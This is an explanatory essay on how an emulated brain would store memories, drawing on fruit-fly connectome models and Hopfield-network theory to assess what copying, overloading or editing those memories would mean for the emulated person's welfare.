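# Duplicating, overloading and editing the memories of an emulated mind, and what this would mean for its welfare

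## What a brain emulation is and how it would store memories

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. People usually imagine emulating a human brain, so the idea is popularly called mind uploading. Nobody has emulated a human brain or a mouse brain. If somebody emulated a human brain, the emulated person's memories would be stored in a computer as numbers, and whoever controlled the computer could in principle copy, add to, weaken or erase them. The effect on the person would depend on how brains store memories and how much of that process the emulation reproduced.

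*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory trace, or engram (the lasting physical change that holds the memory), or report that there was none. Someone could edit the memory itself only in the emulation, because only the emulation holds that person's trace.

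### Scan, model, run

To scan a brain in enough detail, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next. The procedure destroys the brain, so any recordings of its activity have to be made while the animal is alive.

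To turn the map into a model, researchers give each neuron an equation. For flies, they usually use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage rises with excitatory input, falls with inhibitory input and leaks back towards a resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to, and its voltage resets. In the fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. Every synapse has the same weight, 0.275 millivolts, which is positive or negative depending on the sending neuron's transmitter. A connection of twenty synapses is therefore twenty times as strong as a connection of one.

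Researchers run the model by solving all these equations together in small time steps. They feed in sensory signals and read the activity of the neurons that command movement, often with a simulated body attached. They then compare the result with the living animal.

The scanning is largely done for the fruit fly. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the first complete map of an adult fly brain, that of a female, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Two maps published in 2026 also include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the first, published in June. The second, published in September, is of a male and has over 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

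Maps of mammal brains are far less complete. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Unusually, the team had first recorded how more than 70,000 neurons in the same animal responded to videos, so the structure and activity data come from one individual. Estimates for a map of the whole mouse brain range from about five years (*Building Brains on a Computer*, Asimov Press) to 10–15 years (*Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, McGovern Institute). The largest reconstructed piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and proofreaders have finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

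In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a simulation with 86 billion neurons, the full human count, on 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. But as Asimov Press explains, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells, let alone synapses. The model therefore did not contain the scanned person's memories.

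### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks about a sandpit, grooms itself and eats banana. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the mechanism more soberly. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a small set of descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn". Controllers in the virtual body, already trained to imitate a fly's movements, carry out the instructions, and the loop starts again.

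Critics objected that the body produces most of the fly's behaviour. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington supported the objection with an experiment. They joined a model of a nematode worm's wiring to the fly body and trained a network between the two, and the fly could walk. Eon's own head of engineering, Philip Shiu, told The Transmitter for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

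The critics are right about the word "uploaded". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* also asks whether the model carries an individual's memories or synaptic weights, which a real upload would have to do. This model almost certainly does not. As Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each one is. Flies store odour memories largely as changes in synaptic strength. If the female whose brain FlyWire mapped had ever learned to avoid a smell, most of that memory would be missing from a model that gives every synapse the same weight.

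### Can the simulated flies learn?

Eon's fly also cannot learn anything new. Andregg acknowledges that its neurons have no rules for plasticity, the change of synapses with experience, and that it cannot form long-term memories. A memory editor would therefore have nothing to edit in it. Zanichelli and colleagues treat plasticity as something an emulation must capture, and Asimov Press lists it among the few necessary parts, adding that no existing model has all of them.

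Hobbyists and researchers began to fill the gap during 2026. The fullest account is by an independent researcher, Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*. He took the whole-brain fly model, fixed every synapse but one kind, and let that kind learn: 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells, which encode odours, to the output neurons that steer the fly towards or away from a smell. In living flies, dopamine released by punishment weakens these synapses. His rule copies that. After each trial in which an odour comes with punishment, every affected weight falls by

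η × e × d × w₀

where e is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, d the firing rate of the dopamine cells, w₀ the weight given by the connectome, and η a small constant, 0.000005. A Kenyon cell firing 20 times a second while the dopamine cells fire 100 times a second would thus lose 1% of its original strength per trial. After each update the weights also drift 1% of the way back towards their starting values.

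Thirty such trials cut the response of the "approach" neurons to the punished odour from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3. Their response to an odour the fly had smelled without punishment changed little. Asis then taught the same brain to avoid a second odour. The new memory was 85.5% as strong as one formed in an untrained brain, and the first memory kept 88% of its effect.

This memory in a whole-brain model can be read number by number, but it is also partly hand-made. The model has no sense of pain, so Asis injected the punishment directly into twelve dopamine neurons. To keep odours distinct, he had to reverse the sign of 44 cells and multiply one set of connections by eight. Even how much the second memory harmed the first depends on such choices. In the main version, learning the second odour weakened the first memory 5.7 times as much as an equally long pause did. In a single run that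 kept the very weak connections, it weakened the first memory less than the pause did.

A second study, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), suggests that the rule and the wiring may not yet work together. It varied the physiological settings that a connectome does not supply, in a model of the same learning circuit. With the real wiring, the model learned well mainly when one subtype of Kenyon cell made up a small share of the active cells. In recordings from living flies, that share was much higher, about 0.44, and at that level the model mostly failed to learn. Either the model is missing something or the recordings are misleading, and the study could not determine which. Tuning a model until it learns may therefore make it less like the real fly.

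### How brains hold memories

The simulated fly is a small-scale example of the standard account of memory. An experience makes a particular set of neurons fire. Synapses between neurons that are active together change strength, and some of the changes last. Later, a cue such as a smell or a face reactivates part of the original pattern, and the altered synapses steer activity towards the rest. The network therefore reconstructs the memory each time, and the result can vary. Learning also changes how readily a neuron fires and which of its genes are active, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of a memory those changes carry. Anyone who built an emulation by copying only synapses would be assuming that they carry little of it.

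Human memory comes in several kinds, which depend on partly different parts of the brain:

- Episodic memory is memory of events one lived through, such as a particular car crash.
- Semantic memory is knowledge without the occasion of learning it: that cars have brakes, or that one's sister is called Anna.
- Procedural memory is skill and habit, such as driving.

The best-known evidence for the division is the case of Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, and the tissue around it. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events. Yet when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved from day to day, even though he never remembered having done it before.

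One event therefore leaves several traces. To remove the crash, an editor would have to find the memory of the scene, the knowledge that it happened, the habit of tensing the hands at a junction, and the separate memories of each time the person told friends about it. Removing only the scene could leave the person frightened of junctions without knowing why. Over months and years, the memory also comes to rely less on the hippocampus and more on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so an old trace is in a different place from a new one.

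### Why a memory is not a file

A memory trace consists of small changes distributed across very many synapses, and it overlaps with other traces because the same synapse takes part in many memories. A file on a disk, by contrast, has a definite location and boundaries, and someone can delete it without changing the files next to it.

In the simulated fly, no single connection held the memory. The first round of training weakened the plastic synapses by only about 2% on average, which was enough to almost silence the response to the odour. The overlap in the fly was small, because each odour activated only 5.5% to 8.9% of the Kenyon cells and the two odours shared few of them.

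When memory traces overlap, it is hard to remove one memory without damaging others. Suppose a synapse starts with a strength of 1.00. A holiday adds 0.10, the sound of a parent's voice adds 0.25, and a recipe subtracts 0.05. An editor can read only the total, 1.30, and cannot tell from it how much the holiday contributed. Resetting the synapse to 1.00 would remove the contribution of the parent's voice along with that of the holiday. Real synapses are even harder to edit because they have upper and lower limits and drift over time, so the contributions do not add up neatly.

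### Three things "duplicating a memory" could mean

Copying the whole mind would produce two minds, each holding the memory once, in the corresponding synapses. Neither would have more to remember than the original did, and nothing inside either one would be different.

One mind might also come to hold the same memory twice. An editor could write the trace again into other cells, or apply the original change a second time to the same synapses, which would make one stronger trace rather than two separate ones. Merging two copies of a person could have a similar result for the memories they share. From here on, "duplicated memory" means only a memory stored more than once in the same mind, because only then can the repetition affect how the network works.

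The last possibility is to transplant a memory from one person's mind into another's. This would be hard because different brains use different cells to represent the same thing. Even in flies, the Kenyon cells that respond to a given odour differ between individuals. If someone took the synapses that training had weakened in one fly and weakened the same ones in an untrained fly, the second fly might well avoid the wrong smell. A human memory of a kitchen draws on one person's traces for tiles, coffee and a particular aunt. The recipient's traces for these would be different and in other cells, or would not exist. The editor would have to translate the memory, and nobody knows how to do that.

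### Overload, suppression, erasure

The terms for how a memory can go wrong or be deliberately changed are easy to confuse, because in daily life these problems and changes all look like forgetting.

| Term | The trace | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Other memories in the same network disturb it | Becomes weaker, or mixes in parts of those memories |
| Overload | The network holds more traces than it can keep apart | Fails for many memories at once |
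| Suppression | Stays in place | Becomes hard or impossible, but may return with a better cue or some retraining |
| Erasure | Is gone | No cue or retraining aid brings it back |
| Destabilisation | Becomes open to change for a time, usually after recall | Carries on as before, unless something alters the trace before it settles |

The settling that follows destabilisation goes by the name of reconsolidation.

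The difference between suppression and erasure matters most for welfare, because a person may one day recover a suppressed memory, whether or not they want it. The two can look identical from the outside, since a person who says "I don't remember" is giving direct evidence only about recall, and indirect evidence about the trace. In the simulated fly, recall and the trace changed by different amounts. During a pause of 30 trials without training, the plastic synapses lost 26% of their weakening, while the fly's measured response kept 98.2% of its change, because the approach neurons were already so nearly silent that the fading did not show. In a further test, Asis reversed the order, so that dopamine came before the odour and strengthened the synapses. The fly's walking speed returned to 97% of its level before training all four times. Walking speed was almost all-or-nothing, so it cannot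 show whether the memory was gone, but comparing the synaptic weights before training and after the reversal would.

### What an editor could do that a surgeon cannot

That comparison is easy in software but impossible in a living brain. A surgeon can stimulate or cut tissue, and drugs act on whole regions or the whole brain, but neither method lets doctors read the strengths of a patient's synapses, let alone set them one at a time. Surgeons also can't restore the tissue they remove.

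An editor with full access to an emulation could read and write every synapse. The editor could also save the emulation's complete state (a snapshot) and later return the running emulation to that state (a rollback). At one four-byte number per synapse, a snapshot of the human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take 400 terabytes, an amount that data centres routinely store. A faithful emulation would probably need several numbers per synapse, which would make the snapshot several times larger. Rollback is a crude way to remove a memory because it also removes everything else the person has learned, decided or felt since the snapshot.

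Emulation also allows trials on copies. Asis ran two copies of the same brain, with the same random noise, that were identical until one learned the second odour and the other did not. The difference between them showed how much this learning harmed the first memory. In the walking tests he froze the weights so that the fly could not learn from being tested. With a human emulation, someone could likewise make a copy, change some synapses, ask the copy what it remembers, and leave the original alone until the answer is satisfactory. This would be convenient, but if the copies can suffer, it would also be an experiment on people.

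The editor would still need to know which synapses hold which memories. Asis knew this because he had allowed one kind of synapse to change during learning and had taught the fly both of its lessons himself. Nobody would have such a record of a person's life. For anything learned after the emulation first ran, comparing snapshots from before and after would at least narrow the search, though the difference between them would also include everything else from the same hours. No snapshots exist from the decades before the scan, so childhood memories would already be summed together in the first file.

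An editor could look for the synapses that store the memory of a crash by giving a copy a cue, recording which cells respond, and weakening the connections between those cells to see what the copy forgets. Switching off 100 trillion synapses one at a time, at one second per test, would take about three million years of running time, and most tests would show nothing because each synapse contributes so little. The editor would have to change synapses in large groups, and any group large enough to hold the memory of the crash would also hold parts of other memories.

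## What memory models predict when a network stores too much

Since memories share synapses, storing a new one slightly disturbs the old ones. Physicists have worked out how much disturbance a network can withstand, mostly with a model that John Hopfield published in 1982. The Hopfield network is much simpler than a brain, and even simpler than the fly models, but physicists can calculate what happens to its memories as their number grows.

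### The Hopfield network

The network has N neurons, each connected to all the others. At any moment a neuron is either active (+1) or inactive (−1). A memory is a particular arrangement of +1s and −1s across the whole network.

Memories enter the network by a version of Hebb's rule, which people often sum up as "cells that fire together wire together". If two neurons have the same value in a memory, storing it adds 1/N to the strength of their connection. If they have different values, it subtracts 1/N. After P memories, the connection between neurons i and j has the weight

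wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (the sum, over all P memories, of xᵢ × xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the value of neuron i in each memory. No neuron connects to itself.

To recall a memory, someone sets the neurons to a cue, such as a damaged version of the memory, and lets them update one at a time. Each neuron adds up the values of the other neurons, each multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. It becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. The updates continue until no neuron changes.

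The process has to stop because each flip that brings a neuron into agreement with its input lowers the network's energy, and the network has only finitely many arrangements. The energy is −½ times the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs i and j, where s is a neuron's current value, and each flip lowers it by twice the size of the neuron's input. An arrangement in which the network comes to rest is called an attractor. The network is usually pictured as a ball on hilly ground, where the memories are the bottoms of valleys and a cue puts the ball somewhere on a slope.

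In an example from *Cortical Pruning and the Development of Schizophrenia*, Hoffman and Dobscha (1989) store three memories in a network of 16 neurons. They set four neurons to match the first memory and leave the other twelve at zero. One round of updating restores the first memory in all 16 neurons. Changing two of the four neurons in the cue retrieves the second memory instead, using the same weights.

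### Signal and crosstalk

Suppose the network holds P random memories and its state exactly matches the first. It will stay in that state only if every neuron's input has the right sign.

The input to any one neuron has two parts. One comes from the memory the network is in. Each of the other N − 1 neurons pushes by 1/N in the right direction, which adds up to about 1. This is the signal. The rest comes from the other P − 1 memories, which contribute roughly N × P terms of size 1/N. Because the memories are random, about half of these terms push the right way and half the wrong way. They mostly cancel, but not completely: a sum of k random +1s and −1s typically misses zero by about √k. The leftover, called crosstalk, therefore has a spread of about

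√(N × P) / N = √(P/N)

A neuron goes wrong when the crosstalk pushes against the signal with a strength of more than 1. The crosstalk follows a bell curve, so the share of neurons that go wrong is easy to look up. For 1,000 neurons it comes to:

| Memories stored | Spread of the crosstalk | Neurons wrong after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.0004% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.08% |
| 138 | 0.37 | 0.36% |
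| 200 | 0.45 | 1.3% |

Doubling the number of memories from 100 to 200 makes errors sixteen times as common. But at 200 memories only about 13 neurons in 1,000 go wrong at first, so one might expect the network to recall its memories with a few small errors.

### The blackout catastrophe

The errors do not stop at those 13 neurons, because they feed into all the others. If the errors were random, they would lower the signal from 1 to about 0.975 and raise the error rate to about 1.5%, where it would stay. But each of those neurons flipped because the other memories outweighed the right one, so each flip moves the network slightly towards those other memories and strengthens the crosstalk that caused it. More neurons then flip, and the network drifts away from the memory altogether.

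In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated how many memories a network can store before this feedback makes recall fail. For large networks the limit is about 0.138 memories per neuron, or 138 memories in 1,000 neurons. Just below the limit, errors settle at under 2%, but just above it, no attractor remains near any of the memories. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, compare this to a magnet that suddenly loses its magnetism at a certain temperature. The memories all fail together because Hebb's rule stores them with equal strength, so they are subject to the same crosstalk.

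Physicists call this the blackout catastrophe. Some call it catastrophic forgetting, but that term is also used for a different problem in trained artificial networks, where new learning quickly overwrites old.

A blackout can also happen in physical hardware. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (Gökmen, Fruchart and colleagues, 2026) describes a related network, designed to recall memories in sequence, built on a chip whose analogue circuits imitate spiking neurons. The network blacked out at about 0.17 memories per neuron.

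In the blackout, the network fails to recall its memories, but all 200 are still in the weights, added together. Someone with a list of the original patterns could subtract 100 of them and make the other 100 recallable again, with the 0.08% error rate in the table. An overloaded emulation might likewise have lost less than it seemed to, but nobody would have the list of patterns needed to recover its memories this way.

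### Brief recall above the limit

The 1985 calculation covers only the state where the network ends up. Before reaching that state, the network can come close to the right memory.

If the overloaded network with 200 memories gets a cue in which 250 of the 1,000 neurons are wrong, the signal falls to 0.5, while the crosstalk still has a spread of 0.45. If all the neurons then update at once, this first step cuts the number of wrong neurons from 250 to about 130, even though the memory has no attractor. In 1987 Elizabeth Gardner and two colleagues showed that the first few steps can improve a cue in this way at loads of up to 2/π, or about 0.64 memories per neuron, which is more than four times the limit for stable recall.

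In *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, Clark (2026) followed the whole course of recall, using equations for an infinitely large network and simulations with up to 20,000 neurons. The model's neurons have graded activity instead of only two values, which puts the limit at a load of about 0.13. At 0.20, the network moved quickly towards the cued memory and then drifted away from it much more slowly. At its closest, the network's state often matched the memory well. In the hilly-ground analogy, the valley has gone, but the ground where it was is still nearly flat, so the ball rolls slowly there.

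Clark concludes that the "catastrophe" is mostly an effect of looking only at resting states. This seems right, but the stable memories do vanish abruptly at the limit. The best match the network briefly reaches declines smoothly, but it is useful only if another circuit reads it at the right time. That time depends on the cue, because waiting helps with a moderately good cue but hardly at all with an excellent one. Clark points to work by Del Gaudio and colleagues on one possible solution, in which synapses change fast enough during recall to make the brief state stable.

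Sparse wiring may also make the loss of memories less abrupt. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, note that the abrupt loss affects only networks in which every neuron connects to every other. If most possible connections are missing, as in a brain, recall gets worse gradually. An emulated person with an overloaded memory would therefore be more likely to have memories slip away after coming to mind, or come back damaged, than to suddenly develop total amnesia.

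Nobody knows whether living brains use brief recall of this kind. Clark suggests looking for it in recordings of neurons during memory tasks. If they do, the activity should quickly come to resemble the stored pattern and then slowly become less like it. Finding this on trials that the subject gets wrong would be especially informative.

### Parasitic states and the comparison with psychosis

A network can also settle into a parasitic state, an attractor that matches none of its memories. The simplest kind is a blend of three memories, in which each neuron takes the value it has in at least two of them. The blend agrees with each of the three on about 75% of neurons. It is stable because the three memories together push every neuron towards the majority value. Such blends exist even in a lightly loaded network, but there the real memories have wider valleys, so most cues lead to them. As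 the load grows, parasitic states multiply and more attempts at recall end in one. Their number grows roughly exponentially with the size of the network, according to Fachechi and colleagues.

Ralph Hoffman, a psychiatrist at Yale, thought this might resemble mental illness. In *Computer simulations of neural information processing and the schizophrenia-mania dichotomy* (1987), he overloaded simulated networks with memories, which produced misperceptions, loose associations and parasitic states that took control of the flow of associations. He called this breakdown "schizophreniclike". When he instead made the neurons fire more randomly, the networks jumped from one pattern to another, which he called "maniclike".

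Hoffman compared overloaded networks to schizophrenia because the networks' behaviour resembled patients' symptoms. Lanillos, Oliva and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* that a parasitic state represented a hallucination or delusion because it had definite content that did not come from experience. Parasitic states that only altered the course of processing represented a patient's feeling that an outside force controls their mind. The researchers add that Hoffman had no biological evidence that people with schizophrenia have overloaded memories.

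Later models made overload look less likely as the cause of schizophrenia, because other kinds of damage gave similar results. Hoffman and Dobscha stored only nine memories in 100 neurons, well below the limit, and then cut connections, starting with those that were weak for their length. The networks kept working until about 80% of the connections were gone. After that, different parts of a network settled into fragments of different memories. In the three most heavily pruned networks, patches of about 30 neurons locked into a pattern that belonged to no memory, whatever the cue. Loh, Rolls and Deco (2007), in *A Dynamical Systems Hypothesis of Schizophrenia*, simulated almost the opposite problem. Their networks had valleys so shallow that random firing knocked them out of their states, which they linked to distractibility and poor working memory. If too many memories, too few connections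 and shallow valleys all lead to something like schizophrenia, the resemblance is poor evidence for any one of them.

Two comparisons with patients also count against overload. Models in which hallucinations come from a failing memory predict that patients who hallucinate will also have trouble remembering, but Lanillos and colleagues point out that some do not. According to the review *Hallucinations*, Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan compared a later simulation with patients trying to repeat degraded speech, and the best match was a pruned network with an adjustment for dopamine.

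The simulations are even weaker evidence about suffering. People with psychosis suffer from fear, from what they take the voices to mean and from what the illness does to their lives, and the models include nothing that corresponds to any of this. A parasitic state in a network of 100 neurons is a list of 100 numbers, and Hoffman and Dobscha called their simulation "trivially simplistic" compared with a real brain.

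The models do support a narrower worry, that an overloaded memory may return something false instead of a blank. The pattern the network settles into doesn't show whether it is a real memory or a blend. A sane emulated person could therefore remember a quarrel that never happened, which could harm both them and the people they thought they had quarrelled with.

### Ways to avoid overload, and what they cost

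#### Forgetting

The simplest remedy is forgetting. If every new memory slightly weakens all the older ones, the total load levels off and the network never reaches its limit. Zenke and Laborieux describe several ways to do this: dropping the oldest memories from the sum, letting all weights decay a little, or capping the strength of each synapse. They call gradual forgetting a "necessary and healthy consequence" of finite capacity.

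Suppose each new memory shrinks the existing weights in the 1,000-neuron network by 0.5%. However many memories the network stores, the crosstalk then never exceeds what 100 memories at full strength would cause. But older memories have a weaker signal against the same crosstalk, so only the latest thirty or so have a first-step error rate below 0.36%, the rate at which the ordinary network reaches its limit of 138 memories. The network avoids blackout, but it holds fewer good memories and eventually loses all of them.

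#### Synapses with several timescales

*Computational principles of biological memory* (Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, 2015) proposes a more complicated synapse that can slow forgetting. It works like a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse, and learning adds or removes liquid there. Each beaker further along is wider and has a narrower tube, so its level changes more slowly. Later learning soon disturbs the first beaker, but by then part of the earlier change has spread down the row, and it slowly flows back.

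In this model the strength of a memory fades as 1/√t, where t is the number of memories stored since, whereas with simple decay it fades exponentially. In a network with a million synapses, a new memory's signal might be 1,000 times as strong as the noise. If each later memory weakens it by 10%, it sinks to the level of the noise after about 66 more memories, compared with about a million if it fades as 1/√t.

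In this model, each synapse needs several hidden quantities in addition to its strength, and a microscope image of a preserved brain may not reveal them. Someone who built an emulation from synaptic strengths alone would have to guess the hidden quantities. The emulated person might wake with every memory in place and then lose old ones far faster than the original brain would have.

#### Higher-order networks

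Neurons in a Hopfield network interact in pairs. Physicists have also studied networks whose neurons interact in groups of three or more, which can store many more memories. When neurons interact in groups of n + 1, capacity grows in proportion to Nⁿ, where N is the number of neurons. By Clark's figures, 1,000 neurons can store about 130 memories if they interact in pairs and about 80,000 if they interact in threes.

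Clark acknowledges that part of this gain comes from how the units are counted. One can rebuild the same network with ordinary pairwise connections by adding one unit for each memory, and its capacity is then again proportional to the number of units. Some researchers have proposed ways brain cells might achieve higher-order interactions, but these are speculative. An engineer who added such interactions to an emulation of a brain that had none would be running a different kind of brain.

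#### Unlearning and Daydreaming

In 1983 Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed a way to remove parasitic states directly. It fitted an idea that Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison published in the same year, that dreaming sleep clears useless associations out of the brain. The network starts from a random arrangement and settles. Hebb's rule then runs in reverse on whatever it has settled into, reducing each weight by a small amount:

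wᵢⱼ → wᵢⱼ − (ε/N) × sᵢ × sⱼ

where ε is a small number. In a crowded network most random starts end in parasitic states, so repeated unlearning wears these down faster than it wears down the memories. Fewer false valleys remain, and the real ones catch more cues.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Once the parasitic states are weak, more of the random starts end in real memories, and unlearning begins to damage those. Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, removed the problem by strengthening a real memory at every step:

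wᵢⱼ → wᵢⱼ + (1/τN) × (xᵢ × xⱼ − sᵢ × sⱼ)

Here x is one of the stored memories, picked at random, s is the state the network settled in, and τ sets the pace. If random starts lead only to real memories, and equally often to each, the additions and subtractions cancel on average and the weights stop changing. Daydreaming can therefore run indefinitely. In networks of 1,000 neurons, it raised the limit to one memory per neuron, about seven times Hopfield's figure and the most that a network with symmetric connections can hold.

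Random memories are an easy case, however. In brains only a small share of neurons is active at once, so any two memories have most of their inactive neurons in common. Their crosstalk then doesn't average out to zero, and a plain Hopfield network can fail even at a low load. Doi, Ohzeki and Ricci-Tersenghi (2026), in *Daydreaming algorithm for Biased Patterns*, dealt with this by subtracting each neuron's average value before applying the Daydreaming rule. In a test with 200 memories in 500 neurons, this produced wider valleys than the pseudo-inverse rule, an older method that computes the weights from all the memories at once. Doi and colleagues consider Daydreaming the most effective algorithm of its kind at present.

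The rule has a serious drawback for an emulation because it needs the original memories, exact in every neuron, at each step. At the pace Serricchio and colleagues used, a network of 1,000 neurons takes about 256,000 steps to converge. Nobody has a list of a person's memories in that form, and anyone who did could store the list and would have less need of the network. Plain unlearning needs no list, but it would change an emulation's real memories along with the parasitic states, and whoever ran it would have no easy way to tell how much damage it had done.

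### Would a long-running emulation fill up?

Hopfield's limit can't be multiplied by the number of neurons in the brain to estimate how many memories it can hold, because the limit assumes that every neuron connects to every other. If they did, 86 billion neurons could hold about 12 billion memories. With roughly 100 trillion synapses, a human neuron has about 1,200 connections on average, and in sparsely wired networks the limit depends on the number of connections per neuron. Even at 0.64 memories for each connection a neuron has, the figure for networks with very sparse random wiring, the brain would hold fewer than 800 memories, and people obviously remember more than that.

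One reason for the discrepancy is that the Hopfield network uses half its neurons for every memory, so two random memories share a quarter of all neurons as active cells. If each memory used only 5% of the neurons, two of them would share 0.25% and interfere far less. The fly's odour memories are sparse in this way. Each sparse memory holds less detail, but a network can store many more of them. Brains also keep different kinds of memory in partly separate regions. No one has a reliable figure for the resulting capacity.

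Whether an emulation could black out depends largely on how its builders model the synapse. Living synapses have upper and lower limits on their strength, so new learning wears away old learning, and a faithful emulation would forget gradually, as people do. In a computer, a programmer has to add those limits. Without them, memories could pile up as they do in Hopfield's sum, and after enough years the person might start to lose recall of all memories, old and new. Testers might miss this fault because it would appear only after a long run.

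Another simplification, used in Asis's fly model, is to move the weights 1% of the way back towards those of the scanned brain after each update. This protects the network from overload, but under the same rule an emulated person would keep what they knew at the time of the scan and slowly lose everything they learned afterwards. After 300 updates, about 5% of a new memory's original strength would remain.

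Even a faithful emulation could live far longer than any brain has. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year. If memories fade as 1/√t, where t is their age, a memory from 1,000 years ago would be a tenth as strong as one from ten years ago, and a good cue might still revive it. If memories fade exponentially, halving in strength every ten years, practically nothing would be left of the older one. The person would remember recent decades, but could know about their childhood only from having retold it.

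The economist Robin Hanson raises a different problem in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He expects emulations to become less flexible with age even if their simulated brain tissue never decays. He compares them to large software systems, which get harder to change as programmers adapt them to particular tasks, and to older people, who know more than the young but adapt less easily. In the economy he imagines, old emulations therefore tend to retire, and copies started from younger snapshots take over their work.

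Hanson's evidence is suggestive at best. His comparison with software is only an analogy, and in older people the effects of long experience are mixed with those of an ageing brain, which an emulation could avoid. But the memory models give his argument some support. Zenke and Laborieux describe the stability–plasticity dilemma: synapses that change easily learn fast but forget fast, while synapses that resist change keep old memories but store new ones poorly. On this account, an emulation could become rigid long before its memory was full, simply because the synapses that preserved its old memories resisted change. Benna and Fusi's model synapse considerably reduces this trade-off, so how rigid an old emulation became would depend a good deal on how closely real synapses resemble the model.

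An operator could make a rigid emulation flexible again by making its synapses easier to change, but this would put its old memories at risk. Restarting it from a younger snapshot would also work, but it would lose the memories it had formed since then.

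## What memory models predict when memories are duplicated or copies are merged

In the Hopfield calculations so far, each memory entered the network once. If an editor stores the same memory d times, Hebb's rule adds that memory's contribution to every connection d times. The memory's signal, which keeps the network in that memory's pattern during recall, rises from 1 to d.

A duplicated memory also disturbs the others more, and this effect grows faster. When the network recalls a different memory, the duplicated one adds about N terms of size d/N to each neuron's input. Most of them cancel, which leaves a spread of about d/√N. The squares of spreads from independent sources add, so a memory stored d times adds d²/N to the square of the crosstalk, compared with 1/N for a memory stored once. Ten copies of one memory therefore cause as much crosstalk as 100 different memories.

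### What duplication does to the other memories

In a network of 1,000 neurons that holds 101 ordinary memories and one duplicated memory stored d times, the crosstalk against each ordinary memory has a spread of √((100 + d²)/1000).

| Copies of the duplicated memory | Spread of the crosstalk | Neurons wrong after the first step, ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.08% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.2% |
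| 10 | 0.45 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 8% |

The duplicated memory itself has practically no errors from five copies onwards.

These figures are averages, and the damage is very uneven. Two random memories agree on about half of their neurons, but rarely on exactly half. Suppose an ordinary memory happens to agree with one stored 20 times on 53% of neurons. On the other 47%, the duplicated memory pushes the wrong way with a strength of 20 × (0.53 − 0.47) = 1.2, against the ordinary memory's signal of 1. About a third of all the neurons go wrong in the first step, all of them towards the duplicated memory, and the network eventually recalls that memory instead. Only about 3% of random memories agree with the duplicated one this closely. But real memories aren't random. Scenes from the same house or with the same people probably share much of their activity, so duplicating the memory of a funeral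 would be most likely to damage other memories of the family.

A network's size partly protects it from the effects of duplication. In a network of a million neurons with 100,000 memories, storing one of them ten times raises the square of the crosstalk by only 0.1%, and it would take about 316 copies to double it. But these figures cover only the first step of recall, which understates the effect. Karandashev, Kryzhanovsky and Litinskii (2012), in *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model*, found that even in very large networks a single memory of unusual strength "can substantially change a network memory". In their equations, a memory of strength r contributes r²/(1 − Cr)² to the crosstalk instead of r², where C measures how readily the network responds to a small push. The extra factor arises because crosstalk moves the network slightly towards the strong memory, which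 then pulls harder.

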